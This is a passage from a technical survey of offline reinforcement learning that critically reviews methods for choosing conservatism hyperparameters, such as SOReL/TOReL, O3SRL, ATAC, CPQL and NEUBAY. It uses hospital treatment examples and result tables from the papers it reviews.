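Starting with a very large family doesn't avoid the problem. Jiang and Xie point out that enlarging a complete family can make it incomplete, because the new functions may lead to regression targets outside the enlarged family. In supervised learning, by contrast, a larger family can always fit the true function at least as well. If none of the families is complete, ModBE has a weaker guarantee that includes the remaining error.

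ModBE also requires the log to cover every policy, including bad ones. Lee and colleagues kept this requirement because, by their earlier theorem, an equally strong result is impossible if the log has to cover only one good policy. ModBE chooses only the family of functions. BVFT can compare other hyperparameters, including the strength of a penalty, but its guarantee requires even better coverage.

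## Choosing settings with a learned model of the environment

A hospital could also choose a setting by evaluating policies in a learned simulator, but policies can exploit the errors of a single simulator. In *SOReL and TOReL*, Fellows, Wibault and colleagues (2025) therefore train several simulators on the same log and treat disagreement between them as a sign that a score is unreliable. SOReL (safe offline reinforcement learning) trains a policy in these simulators and predicts its return. TOReL (tuning for offline reinforcement learning) uses the simulators to choose settings for other algorithms, including their conservatism parameters. *Fully Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Fellows, Wibault and colleagues, 2026) revises the theory and the experiments.

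### Scoring a policy in several models

Both methods start with a prior, a probability distribution over the possible rules of the environment, and use the log to update it to a posterior. This posterior can't be calculated exactly for neural networks, so an ensemble is used to approximate it. For the robot tasks, the researchers trained ten networks from different random starting points and kept the eight that best predicted held-out rows.

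To score a policy $\pi$, they pick a network $\theta$ at random, simulate an episode $h$ in it, and repeat. The predicted value is the median return,

$$\hat J(\pi)=\operatorname{median}_{\theta,\,h}\,[R(h)],$$

where $R(h)$ is the return of one episode. The spread of the returns indicates how uncertain the prediction is, although it also includes ordinary chance variation between episodes.

Suppose eight networks predict the following survival rates for two policies.

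| Policy | Predictions | Median | Mean | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 0.70, 0.71, 0.71, 0.72, 0.72, 0.73, 0.73, 0.74 | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.70 |
| Bold | 0.50, 0.62, 0.70, 0.76, 0.80, 0.82, 0.85, 0.90 | 0.78 | 0.74 | 0.50 |

The bold policy scores higher on the median and mean predictions, but the cautious policy scores higher on the lowest prediction. Fellows and colleagues prefer the median because a few networks with extreme predictions hardly affect it, and they note that a lower quantile would be more conservative. The quantile is therefore itself a conservatism parameter.

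The table averages the episodes in each network before comparing networks, but the formula takes the median over single episodes. If the reward is 1 for survival and 0 for death, that median is 1 for every policy with a predicted survival rate above 50 per cent, so it can't distinguish these two policies. A median would also miss rare harm. If a policy leads to an excessive dose in one stay in 1,000, the median number of excessive doses is zero. This problem doesn't arise in the robot tasks because their returns vary continuously.

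### The posterior information loss

A predicted value is only as good as the models behind it. The posterior information loss (PIL) measures how far the models are from the truth:

$$\mathcal I_N^\pi=\mathbb E_{\theta}\;\mathbb E_{(s,a)\sim\rho_\pi}\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(P^*(s,a)\,\|\,P_\theta(s,a)\big)\Big].$$

Here $N$ is the number of rows in the log, $P^*(s,a)$ is the true distribution of the reward and next state, and $P_\theta(s,a)$ is one network's prediction of it. The weighting $\rho_\pi$ covers the states and actions that $\pi$ would visit in the real environment, with more weight on early ones because an early error affects every later prediction.

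Fellows and colleagues use the PIL to bound regret, the difference between the return of the best possible policy and that of the policy with the highest average return over the posterior. With $R_{\max}=(r_{\max}-r_{\min})/(1-\gamma)$, the largest regret possible, the bound is

$$\text{Regret}\;\le\;2R_{\max}\,\sup_\pi\sqrt{1-\exp\!\Big(-\frac{\mathcal I_N^\pi}{1-\gamma}\Big)}.$$

The proof uses the fact that the trained policy's return in the models is at least as high as that of the policy that is optimal in the real environment. Its regret is therefore at most twice the largest error in any policy's predicted return. This error depends on the distance between the true and predicted distributions of whole episodes. The KL divergence bounds that distance and adds up over the steps of an episode, so the bound on regret contains the loss divided by $1-\gamma$.

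The bound is vacuous unless the square root is below one half, which requires a PIL below about $0.29(1-\gamma)$. At $\gamma=0.99$ that is 0.0029.

When each network predicts a normal distribution with a known standard deviation, the PIL splits into two terms, $\mathcal I_N^\pi=\mathcal E+\mathcal V$. The model error $\mathcal E$ measures how far the networks' average prediction is from the truth, and the ensemble variance $\mathcal V$ measures how far the networks are from their own average.

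For example, suppose a drug lowers blood pressure by 10 units on average, with a standard deviation of 5, and four networks predict falls of 6, 8, 8 and 10. Their average is off by 2, so the model error is $2^2/(2\times5^2)=0.08$. The predictions have a variance of 2, so the ensemble variance is $2/(2\times5^2)=0.04$. The PIL is the sum of the two, 0.12, but at $\gamma=0.99$ the bound is informative only if the PIL is below 0.0029, about 40 times lower. The networks' predictions would typically have to be within 0.4 units of the true average to achieve that. Fellows and colleagues use the PIL to compare settings and to check whether the models improve as data accumulate, not to calculate a limit on regret.

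### The order of tuning

The user first tunes the settings of the models, such as network size and learning rate, and of the approximate inference, such as the number of networks. The user picks the combination with the smallest PIL among those where model error and ensemble variance are about equal. The user then fixes the models, trains a policy for each candidate policy setting, and keeps the one with the highest predicted value. The models are chosen first because searching over models and policies together for the highest predicted value would favour optimistic models.

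If the terms weren't required to be about equal, making the networks' predictions more similar could lower the PIL without making them more accurate. If all four networks in the example predicted a fall of 8, the ensemble variance would be zero and the PIL would drop from 0.12 to 0.08. The average prediction would be no better, and the variance would no longer indicate that it might be wrong. In a well-calibrated posterior, the truth is typically about as far from the average prediction as the individual networks' predictions are. Fellows and colleagues read a model error much larger than the ensemble variance as a sign of overconfidence, especially if the error doesn't shrink as the log grows.

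Equal averages don't guarantee good calibration, though. Suppose the networks all make the same wrong prediction on half the rows, with a model error of 0.16 and no variance. On the other half, their predictions vary around the right one, with no error and a variance of 0.16. Both terms average 0.08, yet the variance indicates complete confidence on exactly the rows where the networks are wrong. The test also needs a cut-off for "about equal". The experiments use 0.25, which the paper doesn't derive.

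The model error is difficult to measure when outcomes are random. Fellows and colleagues estimate it by the mean squared error on the log, but each row records one patient's outcome, not the average outcome. In the blood-pressure example, random variation between patients would add 0.5 to a model error of 0.08, so comparing the total with the ensemble variance would be a poor test of calibration. The experiments use simulated robots with deterministic physics, so they don't test the estimate on random outcomes.

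### How well SOReL predicted returns

SOReL's own policy has a memory, so it can adapt to what it observes after deployment. The researchers tested it on five simulated tasks: balancing a pole on a cart, swinging up a pendulum, and making robots run, hop and walk. They trained on progressively larger parts of each dataset with three random seeds, then ran the policies in the actual simulator to check the predictions.

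The median prediction followed the real returns closely, and the real returns consistently fell within the range of simulated ones. With small datasets for the running robot, the range was wide and the PIL's two terms were far apart, which was a correct warning against deployment. For the hopping robot, the terms stayed close, but the range remained wide even with more data. When predictions were wrong on small datasets, they were usually too low, which is safer than too high. However, three seeds per task are too few to measure how often a prediction would be dangerously high.

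To compare with FQE, the researchers reset the policy's memory at every step, because FQE evaluates policies that depend only on the current state.

| Task | SOReL's average error | FQE's average error |
|---|---|---|
| Running robot | 120 | 470 |
| Hopping robot | 70 | 550 |

Fellows and colleagues report that SOReL's error is less than a quarter of FQE's. This is true for the hopping robot and for the average of the two tasks, but the ratio for the running robot is slightly over a quarter. The running-robot figure also includes only the dataset sizes at which the PIL passed the calibration test. It is a fair measure of how SOReL would perform for a user who heeds the warning, but it excludes the cases where SOReL's predictions were least reliable.

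The predicted value was also useful for choosing between policy settings. Its correlation with the real return across settings was 0.93 for the running robot and 0.70 for the hopping robot.

The researchers followed only part of the tuning procedure in their experiments. To save computing time, they kept the model and inference settings fixed and used the PIL only to flag unreliable results. They tuned the policy settings for one seed and one dataset size per task (1,000 rows for the pole and pendulum, 200,000 for the robots), then reused them at every other size. The results therefore don't show whether minimising the PIL finds good model settings.

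They also provide little evidence about the upward bias that comes from choosing the highest prediction, because most of SOReL's reported predictions were for settings the researchers had already chosen on a different seed or dataset size.

### Choosing conservatism parameters with TOReL

TOReL replaces SOReL's policy training with an existing offline algorithm. MOPO and MOReL already train an ensemble, so the same procedure can use it directly. For IQL and ReBRAC, which learn without a model, the user trains an ensemble only to compare settings. Fellows and colleagues expect the predicted values for these algorithms to rise and fall with the real returns, but not to be accurate.

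TOReL evaluates all the policies for a dataset on the same models, regardless of the penalty each was trained with. It therefore avoids a weakness of selection by Bellman error, which can reject a pessimistic value function simply because its values are too low.

The researchers used the algorithm implementations and most of the hyperparameter ranges from Jackson and colleagues. They tested on eight datasets, three of their own from robots and five from D4RL, a standard collection of offline logs. In two of the D4RL datasets, a robot hand manipulates a pen or a hammer. Like the paper, the table counts a correlation between predicted and real returns as strong if it is above 0.5 and statistically significant at the 5 per cent level.

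| Algorithm | Main settings varied | Datasets | Strong correlations | Lowest correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReBRAC | Weights on imitation | 8 | 7 | 0.30 |
| MOReL | Uncertainty threshold and penalty | 6 | 5 | −0.53 |
| MOPO | Uncertainty penalty and simulation length | 6 | 4 | −0.68 |
| IQL | Preference for high-value actions | 8 | 2 | 0.00 |

One of IQL's two strong correlations is borderline, with a p-value printed as 0.05.

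ReBRAC gives the best evidence that a learned model can help set conservatism. It tested a wide range of imitation weights, so the candidates included both very free and very cautious policies. MOPO gives less evidence about how to set its penalty strength $\lambda$, because it tested only two values, 1 and 5.

Both negative correlations come from walking-robot datasets. MOPO's was based on six settings and could easily be due to chance, but MOReL's was statistically significant. With MOReL, settings with higher predicted returns tended to have lower real returns. A hospital that trusted such predictions would tend to choose a worse setting, and it couldn't detect the mistake because it would have no real returns to check against.

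Fellows and colleagues also compared TOReL with four OPE methods, using IQL and ReBRAC on the D4RL datasets. TOReL's predictions had a strong positive correlation with real returns in six of the ten cases. The same was true of FQE in four cases, of a doubly robust estimate and importance sampling in one case each, and of DualDICE, which learns weights for single steps, in none. On every dataset, the settings TOReL chose led to returns at least as high as the best achieved with the other methods' choices.

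FQE nevertheless had the higher correlation in three cases. With ReBRAC, its correlation was 0.89 against 0.78 on the walking robot and 0.91 against 0.89 on the pen task. With IQL, it was 0.74 against 0.70 on the hammer task. The OPE methods used settings from an earlier benchmark, so they might have done better or worse with others. The researchers ran about 2,000 experiments and could not repeat them, so the smaller differences are uncertain.

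The last comparison was with the online bandit procedure, which tests policies in the real simulator. With ReBRAC, the bandit needed online samples to match TOReL's choice.

| Task | Online samples needed |
|---|---|
| Running robot | 16,000 |
| Hopping robot | 36,000 |
| Pen | 7,700 |
| Hammer | 5,000 |
| Walking robot | Not matched within the test |

The 2025 version of the paper reported that about as many samples as the dataset contains were typically needed, but the revised figures are lower. An episode for the running robot normally lasts 1,000 steps, so if a sample is one step, 16 test episodes would have been enough.

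### States outside the log

The regret bound uses the largest PIL over all policies, with each policy's PIL weighted by the states that policy would visit. The log has no outcomes for a dose that no physician has given, so the networks' predictions for that dose can't be checked against it. The implementation calculates the PIL on held-out rows, so it gives the same result for a policy that copies the physicians as for one that always gives the untried dose.

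Fellows and colleagues answer that poor coverage appears as greater disagreement between the networks, a warning that standard OPE methods don't provide. When the networks do disagree about unfamiliar cases, a wide spread of simulated returns can prevent a bad deployment. But, as with MOPO, the networks may agree on a wrong prediction, and the PIL on held-out rows can't detect that for cases outside the log.

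The theory has a similar gap. Fellows and colleagues prove that, for a large enough log, the expected regret is at most

$$2R_{\max}\sqrt{1-\exp\!\Big(-\frac{C\,d}{(1-\gamma)N}\Big)},$$

where $d$ is the number of model parameters and $C$ is an unknown constant. For large $N$, this shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt N$. They describe the assumptions behind the result as relatively mild, but one of them is that average fit on the log converges to average fit under $\rho_\pi$. This holds if the rows come from the distribution of the policy under evaluation. In offline learning they come from the behaviour policy instead. If the log covered every policy well, a similar rate might still hold with a larger constant, but that is the all-policy coverage that conservative algorithms try to do without.

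The proof also assumes a smooth model with finitely many best parameter values. The networks in the experiments use ReLU units, which aren't smooth, and many of their parameters are probably redundant, according to the paper. A redundant parameter can change without affecting any prediction, so there may be infinitely many equally good networks. An extension of the theorem drops the assumption that the model can represent the true environment, but adds an error that remains however large the log becomes.

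The constants make the bound uninformative for datasets as small as those in the experiments. Each network has at least 40,000 parameters. With $C=1$, the value the paper uses to plot the bound, and $\gamma=0.99$, the bound is vacuous until the log has about 14 million rows. Fellows and colleagues acknowledge that $C$ is unknown in practice and that the effective number of parameters may be much smaller than $d$. They present the theorem as describing how fast regret falls, and recommend the PIL for judging a particular dataset. Neither theorem gives a guarantee at level $\delta$, because the first depends on a loss that nobody can measure for every policy and the second bounds only the average regret over many possible logs.

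The SOReL experiments largely avoided the problem of coverage. For the pole and pendulum, the researchers used randomly initialised policies. They collected the robot data themselves while an agent was learning, and made sure that it spent enough time performing badly, moderately and well. Without an informative prior, they say, the dataset must include all three levels of performance. A hospital's log is unlikely to include many examples of deliberately poor treatment. TOReL was tested on harder data from D4RL, where the pen and hammer logs come from experts. ReBRAC's correlations were 0.89 for pen and 0.30 for hammer.

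As with MOPO, the code doesn't use the log to learn when an episode ends. It uses hand-written rules for this and for how a new episode starts, although Fellows and colleagues say the models could learn these rules too.

Where coverage is poor, the SOReL and TOReL paper recommends keeping the policy close to the data, with an algorithm's own penalty in TOReL or a pessimistic prior in SOReL. This biases the value estimates, which the paper treats as unavoidable. Someone still has to decide how pessimistic the prior should be. Suppose a hospital uses a prior under which untried treatments lead to poor outcomes. Strengthening it lowers the predicted value of policies that use those treatments, but hardly changes the predictions for treatments that are common in the log. The PIL on held-out rows would stay almost the same, so minimising it can't determine the prior's strength. Choosing the highest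 predicted value would mean choosing the weakest prior.

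## Algorithms that set the parameter themselves or tolerate a wrong one

Some algorithms adjust their own conservatism during training. Proofs or experiments show that others work with many parameter settings, and a few algorithms drop the penalty altogether. In each case someone still has to choose something, although it may be a target, a range or a learning rate instead of a penalty.

### A target gap instead of α

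In the Lagrangian form of CQL, the user sets a target gap $\tau$ and the algorithm finds the penalty strength α:

$$\min_Q\,\max_{\alpha\ge0}\;\;\alpha\,\big(G(Q)-\tau\big)+\tfrac12\,\mathbb E_D\big[(Q(s,a)-y)^2\big],$$

where the gap $G(Q)$ is the term that α multiplies in ordinary CQL, the soft maximum of the action values minus their average under the behaviour policy. If the gap is larger than $\tau$, α rises and pushes it down. If it is smaller, α falls towards zero.

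In the earlier example, 100 patients on treatment A had a mean score of 0.50 and four on treatment B had a mean of 0.70. If the values equal these averages, the gap is 0.79. If the two treatments have equal values, the gap is $\ln 2$, or 0.69. A target above 0.69 therefore leaves B with the higher value, while a target between 0.16 and 0.69 gives A the higher value. No value function can meet a target below 0.16, so α grows without limit.

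The turning point of 0.69 would be the same if B's patients had all scored 1, or if the log were a thousand times larger with the same proportions. In this example, setting the target amounts to choosing whether to trust the averages or the physicians. Real problems have many states that share one α, so the effect is less abrupt, but a doctor would find $\tau$ as hard to interpret as α.

In *Peng's Q(λ) for Conservative Value Estimation in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Kim and Oh (2026) used a target gap only for robot mazes, where they set it to 0.8, and fixed α by hand for their other tasks. Even for the mazes, they list an α between 5 and 10, chosen separately for each dataset.

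### Learning the weight on cost

With a cost budget, the weight $w$ on cost is a natural parameter to learn because the budget provides a target with a clear meaning. O3SRL, the method in *Online Optimization for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning*, treats the search as a game:

$$\min_{0\le w\le C}\;\max_{\mathcal P}\;\;\mathbb E_{\pi\sim \mathcal P}\big[J(\pi)-w\,(J_c(\pi)-\kappa)\big].$$

One side chooses a probability distribution $\mathcal P$ over policies to maximise this penalised value, and the other chooses a weight $w$, up to a cap $C$, to minimise it. Raising $w$ lowers the penalised value of any policy that exceeds the budget $\kappa$.

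For a fixed $w$, finding the best policy is an ordinary offline problem. O3SRL replaces each reward in the log with

$$r'=r-w\,\big(c-(1-\gamma)\kappa\big)$$

and passes the new log to an existing offline algorithm. It then updates $w$ with a no-regret algorithm, one whose average loss over many rounds approaches that of the best fixed choice in hindsight. An older method by Le and colleagues needs two calls to an offline learner and four off-policy evaluations in each round, while O3SRL needs one call to the learner.

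The main theorem concerns the averages of the policies and weights over $T$ rounds. It states that neither side could gain more than

$$\varepsilon=\varepsilon_{\text{off}}(n)+\frac{R_T}{T}$$

by changing its choice alone. Here $R_T$ is the total regret of the weight updates, and $\varepsilon_{\text{off}}(n)$ is the offline learner's expected shortfall from the best policy, given $n$ rows of data.

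If the learned policies earn at most $\Delta$ more reward than the best policy within the budget, the definition of $\varepsilon$ implies that their average cost exceeds the budget by at most $(\Delta+2\varepsilon)/C$. With $C=5$, $\Delta=0.02$ and $\varepsilon=0.1$, this bound is 0.044 excessive doses per stay, almost half of a budget of 0.10. More rounds reduce only the second part of $\varepsilon$. The first part depends on the log and on the offline learner, whose own conservatism parameter someone has to set. It is also an average over possible logs, so the theorem gives no guarantee at level δ.

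The practical version chooses from $K$ fixed weights using EXP3, a bandit algorithm that is more likely to draw a weight if its penalised value has been low. A second theorem adds error terms of order $\sqrt{K/T}$ and $1/K$. The theorem assumes that the offline learner also returns an estimate of its policy's value that is correct on average, although the paper presents this version as avoiding off-policy evaluation. Reliable estimates of this kind are hard to obtain with off-policy evaluation. The proof also uses EXP3's standard regret bound, which requires that the losses in a round don't depend on the weight drawn in that round. Here the learner trains its policy for the drawn weight, so it is unclear whether the bound applies.

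A coarse set of weights could cause a large violation. The earlier policies have survival rates of 80, 84 and 86 per cent and give 0.05, 0.10 and 0.30 excessive doses per stay. If the only weights are 0 and 5, a perfect learner chooses the 86 per cent policy at 0, with a penalised value of 0.86, and the 80 per cent policy at 5, with a penalised value of 1.05. EXP3 would shift towards a weight of 0 because it gives the lower value, even though the resulting policy uses three times the budget.

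### O3SRL with small cost budgets

O3SRL did better in experiments than this example suggests. The researchers tested it with TD3+BC on eight simulated tasks, with a strict cost budget of 5 per episode. Even with two weights, its average cost was close to zero on the six tasks tested. With five weights, it was the only one of nine methods whose average cost stayed within the budget on all eight tasks, and it had the highest reward among the safe methods on two of them. On seven further tasks with a budget of 10, it stayed within the budget on six and exceeded it by 31 per cent on the other.

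In one of the eight passes, on a drone task, one of the three training runs exceeded the budget. The average cost was 0.68 of the budget, with a standard deviation of 1.18. Because costs can't be negative, two runs must have had costs near zero and the third a cost of about twice the budget.

The best evidence for learning the weight comes from a comparison with fixed weights. The table shows results for a drone flying in a circle, with costs divided by the budget.

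| Weight on cost | Reward, budget 5 | Cost, budget 5 | Reward, budget 40 | Cost, budget 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest (0) | 0.90 | 18.18 | 0.90 | 2.27 |
| Second | 0.86 | 16.52 | 0.87 | 2.21 |
| Third | 0.55 | 2.47 | 0.82 | 1.88 |
| Fourth | 0.47 | 0.00 | 0.52 | 0.08 |
| Highest | 0.39 | 0.00 | 0.42 | 0.00 |
| O3SRL | 0.49 | 0.23 | 0.65 | 0.85 |

With the larger budget, O3SRL found a compromise that none of the fixed weights provided. With the smaller budget, it did little better than the fourth weight, but a user with only logged data wouldn't have known to choose that weight.

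The cap $C$ is now an important safety setting. With a cap of 2, the cost on this drone task was 13 times the budget. With a cap of 5 it was 0.23 of the budget, and with a cap of 10 it was zero, but the reward fell from 0.49 to 0.37. The spacing of the weights also matters. At a budget of 40, placing more of them near zero raised the drone's reward from 0.45 to 0.65. The researchers chose to use five weights after comparing rewards and costs on the test tasks, a comparison a hospital couldn't make.

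The tested algorithm also differs from the one in the theorem. It makes only a few policy updates before changing the weight, and returns the last policy instead of the average over all rounds. If meeting the budget requires using a cautious policy most of the time and a riskier one occasionally, the average can stay within the budget even when the last policy exceeds it.

### Improvement over the baseline at any setting

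Another approach is to keep the parameter but make a wrong value less harmful. Cheng, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarially Trained Actor Critic for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, call their algorithm ATAC. It trains a policy against a value function $f$, known as the critic, that tries to make the policy look worse than the behaviour policy while remaining consistent with the log:

$$\hat\pi=\arg\max_\pi \mathcal L(\pi,f^\pi), \qquad f^\pi=\arg\min_f\; \mathcal L(\pi,f)+\beta\,\mathcal E(\pi,f).$$

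Here $\mathcal L(\pi,f)=\mathbb E_D[f(s,\pi)-f(s,a)]$ is the new policy's estimated advantage over the logged actions, and $\mathcal E$ is the average squared Bellman error. A larger β forces the critic to fit the log more closely and makes ATAC less conservative. At β = 0 the recorded rewards do not affect the critic, and the algorithm imitates the behaviour policy.

The improvement result holds for every β ≥ 0. The true value function $Q^\pi$ has no Bellman error, and $\mathcal L(\pi,Q^\pi)$ equals $(1-\gamma)(J(\pi)-J(\pi_b))$. Since the critic $f^\pi$ minimises its objective, the policy's score $\mathcal L(\pi,f^\pi)$ is at most $\mathcal L(\pi,Q^\pi)$. The behaviour policy scores zero under any critic, so the highest-scoring policy scores at least zero, and its return is at least the behaviour policy's.

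The proof assumes that:

- the behaviour policy belongs to the family of policies that ATAC searches;
- the critic's family can represent the true value function of every policy in the search;
- the data follow the behaviour policy's distribution, and the averages are exact, as they would be with unlimited data.

It doesn't require good coverage of any other policy.

Relative scoring is essential here because separate worst-case estimates can favour the worse policy. Suppose physicians have a true survival rate of 50 per cent and a worst-case estimate of 40, while a new policy has a true rate of 45 and a worst-case estimate of 42. An algorithm that compares worst-case estimates would pick the new policy, and fewer patients would survive. ATAC instead compares both policies under the same critic. Cheng and colleagues report that methods based on separate worst-case estimates improve on the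 behaviour policy only at well-chosen settings. In one of their tests, ATAC beat the behaviour policy for β from 0.01 to 10, while the other approach did so only in a narrow range.

The assumption of unlimited data is a serious limitation. The following table applies ATAC's formula to the 100 patients on A and the four on B, assuming A's true mean is 0.50.

| β | Share given B | Mean outcome if B's true mean is 0.70 | Mean outcome if B's true mean is 0.30 |
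|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4% | 0.508 | 0.492 |
| 10 | 11% | 0.522 | 0.478 |
| 50 | 41% | 0.582 | 0.418 |
| 150 | 100% | 0.700 | 0.300 |

If the four patients were lucky, every positive β makes outcomes worse than the physicians'. The result for "any β ≥ 0" doesn't rule this out, because the critic treats a misleading average as exact. Like CQL, ATAC responds to the proportions in the log, not the amount of data. Cheng and colleagues claim improvement for a wide range of β, not for every value, when the algorithm is trained on a finite log.

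The table also shows why a guarantee of doing no worse than the baseline is weak. If B is better, β = 10 meets the guarantee but achieves only 8 per cent of the available gain, and β = 0 meets it with no gain. Cheng and colleagues have a stronger result, that ATAC competes with the best policy the data cover, but it requires an appropriate β. *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2023) restates ATAC's performance guarantee against any comparison policy, with an additional assumption about the data distribution. That guarantee covers every bounded reward function that agrees with the logged rewards on the behaviour policy's states and actions, so it doesn't depend on rewards for unseen treatments.

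Cheng and colleagues suggest starting at β = 0 and raising it while testing the policies in the real environment. This is safer than trying settings in random order, since the first policy is close to current practice. But each test is a real deployment, and the proof bounds only the loss in average reward, not the cost.

ARMOR, a model-based algorithm that Bhardwaj and colleagues published in 2023, uses the same idea with a set of plausible models instead of a critic. It can compare the new policy with any chosen reference policy, such as a written treatment protocol, even if the log doesn't cover that policy. It picks the policy with the largest worst-case advantage over the reference across the models. If the set contains the true environment and the search includes the reference policy, the result can't be worse than the reference, because the reference itself has an advantage of zero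 in every model. A setting is therefore safe if it makes the set wide enough to contain the true environment, but that width can't be fully determined from the log. A wider set gives more protection but may leave no other policy that does at least as well as the reference in every model.

### A smaller penalty with longer returns

Kim and Oh try to make CQL less sensitive to α by changing the regression target. Ordinary CQL uses one logged reward and then the estimated value of the new policy's next action. Their method, CPQL, uses several logged steps:

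$$G_t=r_t+\gamma\big[(1-\lambda)\,Q(s_{t+1},\pi)+\lambda\,G_{t+1}\big].$$

CPQL uses Peng's Q(λ), an older rule from online learning. Its λ is a number between 0 and 1 and is unrelated to the penalty strength in MOPO. At λ = 0, CPQL uses the same one-step target as CQL. At λ = 0.7, it values a treatment as if the physicians would make each later decision with probability 0.7 and the new policy would make it with probability 0.3. The values therefore depend less on rare actions, and a smaller penalty may be enough.

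On logs from a simulated walking robot, CPQL scored well at small α, while CQL's scores varied sharply. CPQL was the best of nine methods, or within 2 per cent of the best, on 22 of 29 datasets. Its scores on the 15 locomotion datasets total 1,252, compared with 1,010 for CQL. Kim and Oh chose an α of 1 or less on 11 of those 15 datasets, while CQL users typically choose 5 or 10.

Part of this gain comes from tuning. On one running dataset and one hopping dataset, the chosen λ was 0, so CPQL learned from one-step targets as CQL does. CPQL scored 66.6 and 31.5, while CQL's scores, taken from an earlier paper, were 47.0 and 7.9. An α of 0.1 might explain these differences, which can't come from longer returns.

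The parameters still varied widely between datasets. Kim and Oh searched 56 combinations of seven α values and eight λ values, and the α they chose ranged from 0.1 to 10. A method that tolerates a range of α on one task can still need very different values on others. One limitation they list is that the method may perform worse on low-quality data, where one-step targets may be better.

Their theory doesn't explain why a small α works. It requires α to be large enough for the value estimates to be lower bounds, and the sufficient size is proportional to

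$$\frac{1}{(1-\gamma\lambda)(1-\lambda)}.$$

At $\gamma=0.99$, this is about 11 times larger for λ = 0.7 than for λ = 0, with all else equal. The formula also divides by a measure of how much the new policy differs from the behaviour policy in each state, so no finite α is enough if the two are identical in any state. A further theorem compares returns with those of the behaviour policy, but it applies to the mixture of the two policies, and sampling errors can cancel the improvement.

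### Training without a penalty

Ni and colleagues' NEUBAY algorithm extends their penalty-free Bayesian method from the two-action problem discussed earlier to robot control. It trains 100 models on the log and simulates each whole episode with one of them, picked at random. Its policy, like SOReL's, has a memory, so it can adapt after deployment.

Without a penalty, overestimated values become a serious problem. Most model-based methods simulate a few steps and then add an estimate of all later reward, weighted by $\gamma^H$ after $H$ steps. At $\gamma=0.99$, this weight is 95 per cent after five steps and 8 per cent after 256. NEUBAY therefore simulates long episodes, often between 64 and 512 steps, so that the result depends more on simulated rewards and less on the value estimate.

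Long simulations can drift away from reality, so NEUBAY stops an episode when disagreement between the models' predictions exceeds its maximum in the log. It also normalises the models' internal signals, which keeps predictions from growing without limit. Lowering the stopping threshold from the maximum to the 90th percentile ended episodes earlier, and the average score on 12 locomotion datasets fell from 80.1 to 22.5 because training again relied on inflated value estimates.

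The table compares NEUBAY's average scores with those of the best conservative model-based method in each group.

| Group | Datasets | NEUBAY | Best conservative method |
|---|---|---|---|
| D4RL locomotion | 12 | 80.1 | 83.6 |
| NeoRL locomotion | 9 | 64.7 | 73.3 |
| Robot hand | 6 | 21.1 | 28.1 |
| Maze | 6 | 28.8 | 64.9 |

NEUBAY had the highest average score on 7 of the 33 datasets, and three of those gains were statistically significant. It was among the best methods on 5 of the 11 low-quality datasets, 5 of the 7 with medium quality and moderate coverage, and only 3 of the 15 with medium quality and narrow coverage. A hospital whose physicians follow similar protocols would probably have data of this last kind.

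Adding a penalty on model disagreement raised the score on one hopping dataset from 54.2 to 105.8 but made results much worse in the mazes. On D4RL locomotion, the average was 80.1 with no penalty, 80.4 with a small one and 57.4 with the largest. Ni and colleagues kept the other settings they had chosen for the version without a penalty, so the comparison somewhat favours that version.

Ni and colleagues still tuned two of NEUBAY's settings for each dataset by running policies in the true environment. One is the share of real data used in training, which they describe as a softened regulariser because a large share limits reliance on the learned models. The other is the learning rate of the policy's memory, where a low rate slows the growth of overestimated values. Both settings partly act as conservatism parameters. For safety-critical applications, Ni and colleagues suggest restoring the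 penalty, which would mean choosing its strength again. They also propose replacing tuning in the true environment with validation in the learned models.

### Choosing the degree of conservatism after training

An algorithm can also learn policies for many degrees of conservatism and choose among them during deployment. Hong, Kumar and Levine proposed confidence-conditioned value functions in 2023. Their value function takes a confidence level as input, along with the state and action, and is trained on many levels at once. A higher confidence level gives a lower, more cautious value estimate. During deployment, the algorithm adjusts the level based on what it has observed so far.

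Training needs no new interaction, but adapting the level of conservatism does. In the two-action example, a hospital could give B to ten patients and keep it if at least six recover. Suppose A's recovery rate is 50 per cent. If B's is 30 per cent, two fewer of those patients would recover on average than if they had been given A. If B's is 70 per cent, there is still a 15 per cent chance that five or fewer recover and the hospital rejects the better treatment. A robot that makes 1,000 decisions in an episode has time to recover from early mistakes, but a hospital stay may involve only 20 decisions, and some mistakes can't be reversed.

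Some constrained methods let the user change the cost budget after training instead. *Online Optimization for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* compares three of them with O3SRL. CAPS switches between policies trained with different trade-offs, CCAC gives the budget to its policy and value functions as an input, and CDT does something similar with a sequence model. These methods need no feedback to select a budget, because the budget is a preference the user can state, but the policy's costs can still exceed it. With a budget of 5, average costs stayed within the limit on six of the eight tasks for CAPS, four for CCAC and two for CDT.

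## Choosing from data while keeping a guarantee

Even when an algorithm adjusts its own conservatism or tolerates a wrong setting, a hospital still has several trained policies to choose from. The hospital can use data to choose one and keep a valid guarantee only if its statistical test accounts for the earlier search.

### Why selection weakens a guarantee

Suppose a hospital trains 20 policies, one for each setting of a conservatism parameter, and all 20 exceed the cost budget. It gives each policy a test that an unsafe policy passes 5 per cent of the time. If the tests are independent, the chance that at least one unsafe policy passes is

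$$1-0.95^{20}\approx 0.64 .$$

The hospital would then deploy a policy that passed, and might report a 5 per cent risk of error. Each test worked as intended, but the 5 per cent applies to a policy chosen before the test, and the hospital chose this one because it passed.

Tests that use the same held-out data aren't independent. If the 20 policies were nearly identical, they would pass or fail together and the risk would stay close to 5 per cent. The hospital usually doesn't know how the tests depend on each other, so a guarantee has to cover the worst case, in which the 20 risks add up to 100 per cent.

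*Statistically Valid Post-Training Hyperparameter Selection* (Farzaneh and Simeone, 2026) describes ordinary tuning as a best-effort procedure. It picks the setting with the lowest measured risk, which may be low partly by chance, without stating how likely that choice is to fail. The alternative is to set a risk limit in advance and test which settings are below it.

### One candidate and one test

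The simplest fix is to split the log. The hospital can use the first part however it likes, for example to train policies with many penalty strengths, compare them by FQE or Bellman error, and choose one. It then tests only that policy on the second part, the calibration set, which it has not used before. Because there is only one test, the 5 per cent guarantee still holds however long the search was.

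This makes a hand-set conservatism parameter much less of a problem. A badly chosen value may produce a policy that fails the test, but it can't make the test invalid. Someone could guess $\lambda$ in MOPO or $\alpha$ in CQL, as long as nobody used the calibration set to make the choice.

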